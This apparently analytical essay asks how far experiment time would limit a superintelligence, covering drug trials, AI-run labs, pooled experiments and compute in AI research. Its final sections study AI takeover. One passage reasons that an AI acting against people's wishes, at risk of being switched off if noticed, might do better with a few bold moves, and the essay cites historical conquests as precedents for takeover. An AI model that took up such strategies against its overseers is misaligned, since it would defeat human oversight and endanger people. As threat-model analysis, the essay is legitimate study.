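### How long drug trials take

According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, drugs that succeeded in 2011–2020 took about 10.5 years from their first human trial to approval. Phase I, which mainly tests safety, took 2.3 years. Phase II, which looks for signs that the drug works, took 3.6 years. Phase III, which tests it on large numbers of patients, took 3.3 years, and the regulators' review took 1.3. Other studies give shorter times. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated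 drugs* reports a median of 7.2 years from first trial to application for approval for the rare-disease drugs it covers. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports a median of 7.3 years from the start of clinical development to authorisation for the medicines it covers.

Biology does not require all of this time. The infectious disease study covers medicines registered in Europe over a ten-year period. The slowest, an antibiotic, took more than 18 years (223 months). Its makers had to change the manufacturing process several times, and one company applied for approval and then withdrew. The two fastest were COVID-19 vaccines, which took eight months.

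Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. Small benefits are hard to distinguish from chance, so detecting them takes many patients. A common rule of thumb is that each group in a trial needs about 16/*d*² patients, where *d* is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation of outcomes between patients. A drug with a *d* of 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients in each group, while one four times as effective needs only 100. If a superintelligence designed much better drugs, their trials could be much smaller and would often finish sooner.

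The vaccines had other advantages, though. The virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Even if a drug works perfectly, a trial of it can't produce results in a few months if the disease is slow, and a one-year trial can't detect a side effect that appears after five years.

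Changes in regulation have saved some time. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* examined 340 treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2015 and 2022. Median clinical development time was 7.2 years for treatments outside the agency's faster programmes and 4.9 years for those with accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. That is about 1.5 times faster, but regulators choose promising drugs for these programmes, and such drugs might have moved faster anyway.

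The FDA has since gone further with a pilot programme that approved new uses of two cancer drugs 44 and 55 days after the companies applied, according to BioWorld's *Viridian sinks on top-line phase III elegrobart data in TED*. But abolishing review would cut the total only from 10.5 years to 9.2, a speed-up of 1.14 times. The agency also now asks for one main trial by default instead of two. BioWorld's *Changing US FDA trial default a global matter* warns that the agency may be overstating the benefits, because regulators in other countries and the insurers who pay for drugs may still want more evidence.

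The speed of each round matters to Amodei's forecast for medicine because he expects to need "a few tries". Several tries fit into his 5 to 10 years if each drug takes the one year he thinks possible, but not even one complete try fits if a round takes 10.5 years. His forecast therefore depends heavily on whether drugs for diseases that progress more slowly than COVID-19 can routinely be developed as quickly as its vaccines were.

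### Drugs designed by AI

AI has so far mostly shortened the part of drug development that comes before clinical trials. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes the first drug for which AI chose both the target in the body and the molecule. Insilico, the company that made it, took 18 months to go from identifying the target to choosing a molecule to develop, compared with three to four years by traditional methods. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports in *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* that Insilico had to test only 78 molecules.

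If finding a molecule by the traditional method takes 3.5 years and the trials and review take 10.5, the whole process takes 14. Cutting that step to 18 months shortens the process to 12 years, making it 1.17 times as fast. If AI found the molecule instantly, the process would be 1.33 times as fast as the original.

The drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In its phase II trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while patients on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients, divided between the placebo and more than one dose, so a larger trial could easily find a smaller benefit. DonanımHaber describes the drug as the first designed entirely by AI to reach the last stage before approval. Singh reported in February 2026 that the FDA had not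 yet approved any drug discovered by AI.

Money doesn't remove the wait for experiments either. BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* reports that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind, has raised at least $7.7 billion but has not yet tested a drug in people.

AI could help more by raising the share of trials that succeed. Regulators approve only about 12% of the drug candidates that companies test in people, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from companies built around AI advance from phase II, compared with 29% across the industry. If the other stages stayed the same, this would raise the approval rate from 12% to about 19%. Each trial would still take as long, but the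 industry would get over 50% more drugs from the same number of candidates. The figures come from limited data, and these companies may have picked diseases that were already well understood.

Some companies try to predict the outcome of a trial before it finishes. In July 2026 one of them, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials, and by October it had been right about five of six, KSL reports. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because someone tossing a coin for each trial would get at least five right about 11% of the time. If such predictions prove reliable, they will save years by steering companies away from drugs that would fail, but regulators would still require trials of the rest.

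### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has almost no experimental part. A mathematician needs no cells or patients. If she writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, often within minutes. By the speed-up formula, faster thinking should therefore help mathematics much more than medicine.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hasn't released. They include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry, for one special class of shapes. Many of the manuscripts come with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Outside mathematicians had not verified the collection when it appeared, so the number of manuscripts can't be taken as the number of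 new theorems.

If an expert needed two weeks to check each manuscript in such a collection by hand, one person would take about 28 years to get through all 722, and a hundred people would take over three months. Formal proofs remove most of this work. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement typed into it, but a person still has to check that this is the statement the manuscript claims to prove. Once machines produce proofs faster than people can read them, whatever a computer can't check will be checked only as fast as people can read.

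### Computing power in AI research

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in how long its tests take. A programmer can test most code in seconds, but finding out whether a new training method works on a large model requires training one, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Yet in September 2026 it reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible because coding is only part of a research project. Suppose that coding once took 40% of a project's time and that Claude now does 80% of it instantly. The project would take 32% less time, making it about 1.5 times faster. Even if all the coding took no time, the project would be only about 1.7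 times faster. The real gain may be smaller, since writing 80% of the code may not save 80% of the coding time. Staff may give Claude the easiest code to write, and they still have to review what it produces.

Experiments also use most of the computing power in AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into the final training of models it released. They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes little computing, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes a lot, as in redesigning a model's basic structure. Some of the easily checked improvements are also limited in size. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

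Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies value them, but it doesn't show whether thought could replace them. Suppose a company can afford 100 large experiments a month and its researchers think of 100 worth running. If AI produces 10,000 good ideas instead, the company still runs 100 experiments, so it benefits only to the extent that the AI can predict which ideas are best.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using much more computing per researcher, the two inputs are probably substitutes.

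Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory answers. When they measured the raw amount of computing, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. But as the best models grow, an experiment may need to grow with them to be informative. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the best models a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought adds nothing without extra experiments.

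Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used in training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs, though the two sources may define training differently. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would if the true ratio changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their second model also in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the inputs they built the model to study.

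Researchers often test an idea on a small model and extrapolate to a large one. If they can learn from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same computing power is enough for a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu's models treat this skill as fixed, and they note that their conclusions assume AI is no better at it than people. A superintelligence might be better at it. If it could extrapolate reliably from much smaller experiments, it would need far less computing power for each result, even if large experiments and thought are close complements today.

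Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive. They ask AI companies to publish how much computing goes to experiments in each area and how this changes over time.

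## Parallel, pooled and automated experiments

Researchers who are waiting for experiments can sometimes shorten the wait by changing the experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways to do this in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*:

- Find a faster test that is about as reliable.
- Run many quick but less reliable tests at the same time.
- Combine several tests and untangle the results afterwards.
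- Build instruments that run the tests faster.
- Prepare for every likely answer and skip the test.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest thinking harder about old data, which works only where the records contain the answer, and using simulation, which works only where the model is good enough. They imagine a civilisation of brilliant scientists and workers who run at 10,000 times human speed. A two-week experiment would feel to these people like about 380 years, so they would have a strong reason to look for faster methods. Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how much time each method would save, and the savings differ enormously.

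### Faster tests and weaker tests

Engineers can find out whether an electronic part will last ten years without waiting that long by heating it. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C. By that rule, a part kept 50°C hotter than usual ages about 32 times as fast, so ten years of wear takes less than four months. This works only if heat speeds up the same wear that would have happened anyway, and too much heat may destroy a part that would have lasted for decades.

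As with a simulation, someone usually has to check a quick test against slow results before relying on it. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs passed the quick test of suppressing irregular heartbeats, but a large trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo.

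Repeating a weak test works well when its errors are random. If a test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 independent runs is right about 98% of the time, and all 25 can run at once. But repetition can't remove an error that every run shares. If a drug affects mice differently from people, testing it on 25,000 mice instead of 25 won't correct the error.

### Ten pools for 1,024 compounds

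Combining tests can turn a long series of experiments into a single round. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds is active. A test on a mixture shows whether the active compound is in it, and each test takes a week. A chemist can mix half the compounds, test the mixture, and keep whichever half contains the active one. After ten halvings only one compound is left, so the search takes ten weeks.

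She can get the same answer in one week with the same number of tests. She numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number in binary, using ten digits. Pool 1 contains every compound whose first digit is 1, pool 2 every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each pool holds 512 compounds, and she tests all ten pools at once. If pools 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 are active, the active compound's number is 1001100101 in binary, or 613. No scheme can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible combinations of results.

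Noise raises the number of tests needed. If each test is wrong 5% of the time, all ten results are right only about 60% of the time. Testing each pool three times and taking the majority result raises this to 93%, but takes 30 tests. A better design could use fewer, although information theory implies that no design could be reliable with fewer than about 14. Between 30 tests and that limit, the chemist can replace tests with thought, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

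The search is also harder if several compounds are active. If compounds 1 and 2 are both active, the last two pools are active, just as they would be for compound 3 alone. The chemist could detect that more than one compound was active by adding ten more pools, one for each digit position, containing the compounds with a 0 there. Two different numbers differ in at least one digit, so both pools for that digit would be active. But she still couldn't tell whether the active pair was 1 and 2 or 0 and 3 without another test.

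If two of 1,024 compounds are active, there are 523,776 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes at least 19 tests. Identifying ten active compounds takes at least 79. Designs that finish in one round usually need more than the minimum, but still far fewer tests than testing all 1,024 compounds separately. The advantage disappears when active compounds are common, because nearly every pool is then active. In 1960, Peter Ungar proved that if each item independently has more than about a 38% chance of being positive, no pooling scheme beats testing the items one by one.

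Chemistry also limits pool size. Each compound makes up only 1/512 of its pool, which may be too little to detect, and some compounds may react with each other or hide each other's effects, so real pools often have to be much smaller.

### Preparing for every answer

In 1977 the US Navy launched a test satellite with an atomic clock and a circuit that could correct the clock for relativity. Engineers left the circuit off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by an amount within 1% of the prediction, and then switched the correction on. Yudkowsky and Soares give a slightly inaccurate account of this, writing that the first GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that allowed for relativity and one that didn't.

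The engineers could easily prepare for both answers because one switch covered them. They still needed the test, but they didn't have to launch another satellite once they had the result. The tactic becomes harder when several questions are open at once, since ten possible answers to each of three independent questions make 1,000 combinations. It fails if the answers call for incompatible actions, as when a drug that a patient needs under one diagnosis would be fatal under another.

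The number of combinations also limits how far parallel experiments can replace serial ones. Suppose a chemist plans five yes-or-no experiments, and the design of each depends on the results so far. To finish in one round, she has to run every experiment she might turn out to need. There is one possible first experiment, but there are two possible second ones, four possible third ones, and so on. For *k* steps, the total is

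1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*k* − 1) = 2^*k* − 1

Five steps take 31 experiments and ten take 1,023. Twenty would take more than a million, of which she would use only 20. She can also compromise by covering a few steps at a time. If each experiment takes two weeks, she has these options for ten steps:

| Steps covered in each round | Experiments in each round | Total experiments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
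| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 weeks |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 10 weeks |
| 5 | 31 | 62 | 4 weeks |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2 weeks |

Halving the original time takes only five extra experiments, but cutting it from four weeks to two takes 961 more. A laboratory that can run *M* experiments at once can cover log₂(*M* + 1) steps per round, so doubling its size adds about one step per round. This gain is logarithmic in the laboratory's size, just as the prediction horizon of a chaotic system grows with the logarithm of precision.

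A good reasoner can get around this in two ways. One is to redesign the experiments so that they no longer depend on each other. Repeatedly halving a set of 1,024 compounds takes ten tests in sequence, each depending on the result of the last. Covering every branch in advance would take 1,023 tests, but the binary pools take only ten, which can all run at once. Nobody knows how many real research problems have such a shortcut.

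The other approach is to predict the results and prepare only for the likely ones. Suppose the chemist can predict each result with 90% accuracy. She runs all ten experiments at once, designing each on the assumption that her predictions for the earlier ones are right. When a prediction turns out wrong, she redesigns the later experiments and runs them again. On average she needs 1.9 rounds and 14.5 experiments. If her predictions were no better than coin tosses, she would need 5.5 rounds and 32.5 experiments. Better prediction can therefore save a lot of time even when every result still needs checking.

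### Waits that parallel runs cannot shorten

Running more experiments at once doesn't help if a step needs the physical product of the one before. Removing that obstacle takes a new method. Biologists who wanted mice with two altered genes used to breed them from mice that each had one, and using more mice didn't shorten the pregnancies. In 2013 researchers used CRISPR to alter both genes in a fertilised egg, which made that breeding step unnecessary.

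Some processes are inherently slow. For example, adding patients to a short drug trial doesn't reveal side effects that take years to appear. Researchers who study ageing can compare people who are now 50, 60 and 70 instead of following one group for 20 years. This kind of comparison doesn't work for a new drug, because nobody has taken it for that long.

### The Human Genome Project

A new instrument speeds up research only if it saves more time than it takes to build. If a team spends two years building a machine that cuts a two-week test to one day, it saves time overall only if it has more than 56 such tests to run in a row. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether an AI could order a bacterium that makes a whole set of drugs at once, or one that obeys radio signals. They don't offer a design for either, and designing them might take many experiments.

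Yudkowsky and Soares have a better example from history, the Human Genome Project, which was an international effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA. They write that it was expected to take 15 years and $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the mapping, they write, took place in the final two years, with improved methods and equipment.

Official records support the claim about the schedule. The project began on 1 October 1990, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which helped lead it. On 14 April 2003, NHGRI (2003) announced that the project was complete, more than two years early. The Scientist's *The Long Road to a Complete Human Genome* gives the budget as $3 billion, and NHGRI confirms that the cost was below the original estimate. The usual figure for the final cost is about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars,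 which matches the claimed saving.

The claim about the final two years is misleading. The Department of Energy's *Research Goals* dates the rough draft to June 2000, almost three years before the project ended. Scientists spent much of the remaining time correcting errors and closing gaps. The finished sequence covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, not the whole genome. Researchers didn't publish a version without gaps until 2022.

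The Human Genome Project took 12.5 years instead of the planned 15, making it 1.2 times as fast as planned. NHGRI attributes the early finish partly to a focus on developing technology, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but competition from the private company Celera also sped up the project. The work suited parallel effort unusually well, because laboratories could read different stretches of DNA at the same time.

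The gains since then are better evidence for the power of instruments. Reading a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. A single machine can do it in about a day, although the work is easier now because the project's sequence is available for comparison. Better instruments can make some measurements thousands of times faster. But developing them took many people about two decades, and nobody knows how much of that time was spent on thinking that a superintelligence could have done faster.

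### Laboratories run by robots

Automation can speed up a series of experiments even if each depends on the last. PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University, searched for brighter lead-free nanomaterials by running reactions in tiny droplets. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* reports that the system completed 120 experiments in 12 hours and used the results to choose the next recipes. A chemist running four experiments a day would need 30 working days to do as many.

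Running experiments faster is less useful if the results can't be trusted. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them in furnaces and scan the product with X-rays, and AI programs interpret the scans and choose the next recipe. In 2023 its developers claimed that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days, or 43 with some human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. They thought that two-thirds were probably known compounds with less regularly arranged atoms than predicted, and that automated analysis of such X-ray scans wasn't yet reliable.

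A-Lab's developers have since withdrawn part of the claim. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they meant the materials were new to the laboratory's software, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the scans by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, had already accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The argument over what the 17 days of experiments had produced lasted more than a year.

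The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), still contains useful evidence about substitutes for experimental time. A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and roughly 30% of them produced the intended material. It also recorded how pairs of ingredients reacted, so when a new recipe led to a mixture it had seen before, it could infer the rest of the reaction and skip further tests. This reduced the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%.

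However, A-Lab heated samples for only four hours, and slow reactions hindered the synthesis of 11 of the 17 materials it clearly failed to make. When the researchers reground some of the samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more of the materials. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, A-Lab now works at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but a jammed rack can still halt it until someone helps.

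OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the company's general-purpose AI model GPT-5 made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. OpenAI then connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

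Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds of experiments over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, covering 29,527 mixtures, or about 36,000 with further tests. The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published method. Only two of the 480 plates of mixtures that GPT-5 designed for the six rounds had serious design flaws. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory had set the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

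People did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the robots, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and fixed problems with measuring out liquids. They also improved the DNA and cell extract used in the mixtures. A large improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had internet access and the paper describing the earlier record, but that round also used the improved DNA and extract. Because these changes came together, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from GPT-5's reasoning. Smith and colleagues took the $698 figure from the earlier paper and report no comparison with an ordinary search program using the same robots.

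OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the result covers one protein and one system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the improved mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory method clearly showed only six.

The schedule suggests that such work could go much faster. Each mixture usually had to react for 20 hours, so if all the mixtures in a round had reacted at the same time, the six rounds would have taken five days of waiting, less than 3% of the six months. Most of the remaining time presumably went into preparation, waiting for equipment and making improvements between rounds, which more machines and better planning could reduce. The last three rounds took only two months.

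Other laboratories already run far more experiments at once. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million a week, according to Scientific American. If they could all run at the same time, they would cover every branch of 21 yes-or-no steps. Recursion has several drug candidates in clinical trials, but the magazine describes the benefits of this approach as unproven for most of the industry. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for science, told the magazine that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are limited by intelligence, not by the number of experiments. Beam has a commercial interest in this view, but it fits the arithmetic, since a better choice of experiment can save more time than a much larger laboratory.

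In biology, as in AI research, AI can produce more ideas than anyone can test. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids. The researchers chose to test hypotheses about five of the amino acids, and people still did some of the physical work.

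### Advice for untrained hands

An AI without robots has to rely on people, who may not be able to do what it tells them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five biology tasks, including growing cells. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, while the rest could use only the internet.

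AI access made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that video may teach manual skills better than written advice.

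The trial can't rule out a useful benefit. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The combined analysis wasn't part of the original plan, so it is weaker evidence than a test of a prediction made in advance.

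AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. Better models might make fewer mistakes about DNA and notice more in a photograph of a failed experiment. The participants were also beginners, who may not recognise bad advice or know what to ask. An AI that could hire experienced technicians would have less of this problem, and one that could rent a laboratory like Ginkgo's would mainly need people to prepare materials and keep the robots working.

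## Gaining an advantage over rivals without precise prediction

An agent can win a contest by doing better than its opponents, even if all of them fall far short of what physical law allows. A sprinter, for example, can win by a tenth of a second without coming near the fastest speed a human body could reach. Finding a cure for a disease, by contrast, takes much the same experiments however many laboratories are looking for it.

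A forecast can give an advantage simply by being better than a rival's. In June 1944, Allied forecasters correctly expected a short break in the stormy weather over the English Channel. German forecasters, who had far fewer reports from the Atlantic, expected the bad weather to continue, and several German commanders were away from their posts when the Allies landed in Normandy. The Allied forecast reached only a day or two ahead, well short of the limit that chaos sets, but it was better than the German one, largely because the Allies had better data.

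A strategic advantage is a lead large enough to win contests reliably. Such a lead is impossible in tic-tac-toe and fair lotteries, but possible in many other contests.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky can't foresee either player's moves. He can only guess the best move he can find himself, whoever is playing. His belief that Kasparov is better is a prediction that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through a strange city can't predict each turn, but can predict that they will arrive.

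One reader objects that anyone can predict that a pinball will end up in the hole, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replies that we can predict where the pinball ends up from the chances at each bounce alone, whereas predicting Kasparov's win requires knowing that he is trying to win.

Yudkowsky's Kasparov example shows that an observer who can't describe a winning plan shouldn't conclude that a stronger opponent lacks one. Kasparov himself still has to look several moves ahead, though he doesn't have to foresee the whole game. But Yudkowsky's confidence in Kasparov rests on years of results against strong players. A superintelligence would have no such record in politics or war, so an observer would need other reasons to expect it to win there.

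### Gambler's ruin

A skilled poker player has an advantage even though nobody knows which card will come next. Suppose she gains an average of 5 chips per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 90 chips. After 100 hands, she is ahead only about 52% of the time. But her average total gain grows in proportion to the number of hands, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After 10,000 hands she is ahead 71% of the time, and after 100,000 hands she is ahead 96% of the time.

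She also has to avoid going broke before her skill pays off. Mathematicians study this as the gambler's ruin problem. Two players bet one unit per round until one of them has nothing left. If the first player starts with *a* units, the second starts with *b*, and the first wins each round with probability *p*, the first player's chance of ruining the second is

*P* = (1 − *r*^*a*) / (1 − *r*^(*a* + *b*)), where *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*

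In a fair game, where *p* is 50%, a player with *a* units has an *a*/(*a* + *b*) chance of ruining an opponent with *b* units. A player with 10 units would ruin an opponent with 30 only 25% of the time. If the poorer player wins 55% of the rounds, *r* is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818, so *r*¹⁰ is 0.134 and *r*⁴⁰ is 0.0003. The chance of winning the whole contest rises to (1 − 0.134)/(1 − 0.0003), or about 87%, even though the player can't predict any single round much better than chance.

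This result is fragile, as a few changes show:

| Change to the game | Better player's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| No change | 87% |
| Bets of 5 units instead of 1 | 41% |
| Bets of 10 units | 33% |
| The edge disappears after 100 rounds | just under 50% |
| Each round carries a 1% risk of a fatal loss | 11% |
| A single round decides everything | 55% |

Larger bets give the better player fewer rounds in which to benefit from the edge and make an early run of bad luck more dangerous. With bets of 10 units, the better player has a 45% chance of going broke in the first round. If the opponent learns to play equally well after 100 rounds, the better player will have gained at most 10 units on average by then, and will have no more than an even chance of winning from there.

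The fatal loss has the largest effect because the original game lasts about 246 rounds on average, which gives even a rare disaster many chances to happen. For an AI working against people's wishes, the disaster might be that someone notices and switches it off. Such an AI might do better to gamble on a few bold moves than to exploit a small edge patiently.

The richer player's wealth matters little, since even an opponent with unlimited money would ruin the better player only about 13% of the time. The better player's own reserves matter much more. Starting with 2 units instead of 10 would cut the chance of winning from 87% to 33%. But the model assumes that wealth doesn't affect who wins each round, and in most real contests it does. A larger army is more likely to win each battle, and a richer company can hire better lawyers for each lawsuit.

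### Chess with missing pieces

In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* (2023), titotal argues that if resources help in every round, enough of them should overcome any advantage in skill. The essay uses chess games in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. titotal's rating was about 1100, while Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, had an estimated rating of 3549. By the standard formula, a player rated 400 points above another should score about 91% of the points. With equal pieces, titotal's chance of beating Stockfish was less than one in a million.

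When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding serious mistakes and trading pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points, titotal started with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Trading all the bishops and knights would increase that lead to 50%, with 27 points against 18, and leave Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

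However, Stockfish was a poor test of how far skill could go. It chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply well, so when losing it may pass up traps that a weak player would fall into. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on DeepMind's AlphaZero, have since trained a version to play with missing pieces. A contributor to the forum discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) describes it as playing the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest, and avoiding trades unless forced. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in such games, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension.

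The specialised training made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara won six games, lost two and drew two against an earlier version that started without a knight. In December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, played the new version with the same handicap. He won one game, lost six and drew seven. Two of the world's best players then did even worse in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Fabiano Caruana lost 8.5–0.5 in January 2025, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), and The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2.

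People do much better against Leela when they have time to think. The same week that Caruana lost, Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster with a much lower rating, played eight games with an hour on his clock plus 30 seconds per move. He won two, lost one and drew five. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one. Leela already plays well in about a second, and its chances depend on mistakes that its opponent could avoid by thinking longer.

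Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) shows roughly how much extra thinking time helps human players. In slow games in November 2025, Leela started without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166, well below grandmaster level. It won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, a score of 71%. In blitz with the same handicap, it had scored 75% against grandmasters in the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. The report estimates the difference between people's fast and slow play in these games at about 600 rating points.

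Skill can make up for only a limited material disadvantage in these games. The same report estimates that in slow chess, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (March 2026) described a blitz challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. Titled players played more than 400 games at the slower of the speeds allowed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, finished ahead, by 20–14.

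titotal was therefore right that enough extra pieces beat any skill. Someone who never made a serious mistake would win with an extra queen against any opponent at all. But the experiment with Stockfish badly misjudged how many pieces that takes. The Jerusalem report says that even with an extra queen, a person needs to be close to International Master strength, one title below grandmaster, just to break even with Leela in blitz. titotal may have had more time to think, which explains part of the difference. Even so, a program that is unbeatable in ordinary chess turned out to be far from the best possible player without a queen, and nobody could have learned that from its rating.

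These results don't show how large an advantage people would need over a superintelligence. titotal acknowledges this, noting that the real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, which all favour the more intelligent side. But the difference in resources could be far greater than a queen. An AI caught early might face all the world's armed forces while still depending on people for electricity and computers. Chess also leaves out getting opponents to change sides, which is one of the main ways small groups have beaten large ones.

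### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the future of AI, looked for real contests in which a small force beat a much larger one. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he argues against the idea that an AI could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. He gives three examples from the early sixteenth century:

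- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he and his allies captured the capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people.
- Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor in an ambush and ruled through him and later through other local leaders.
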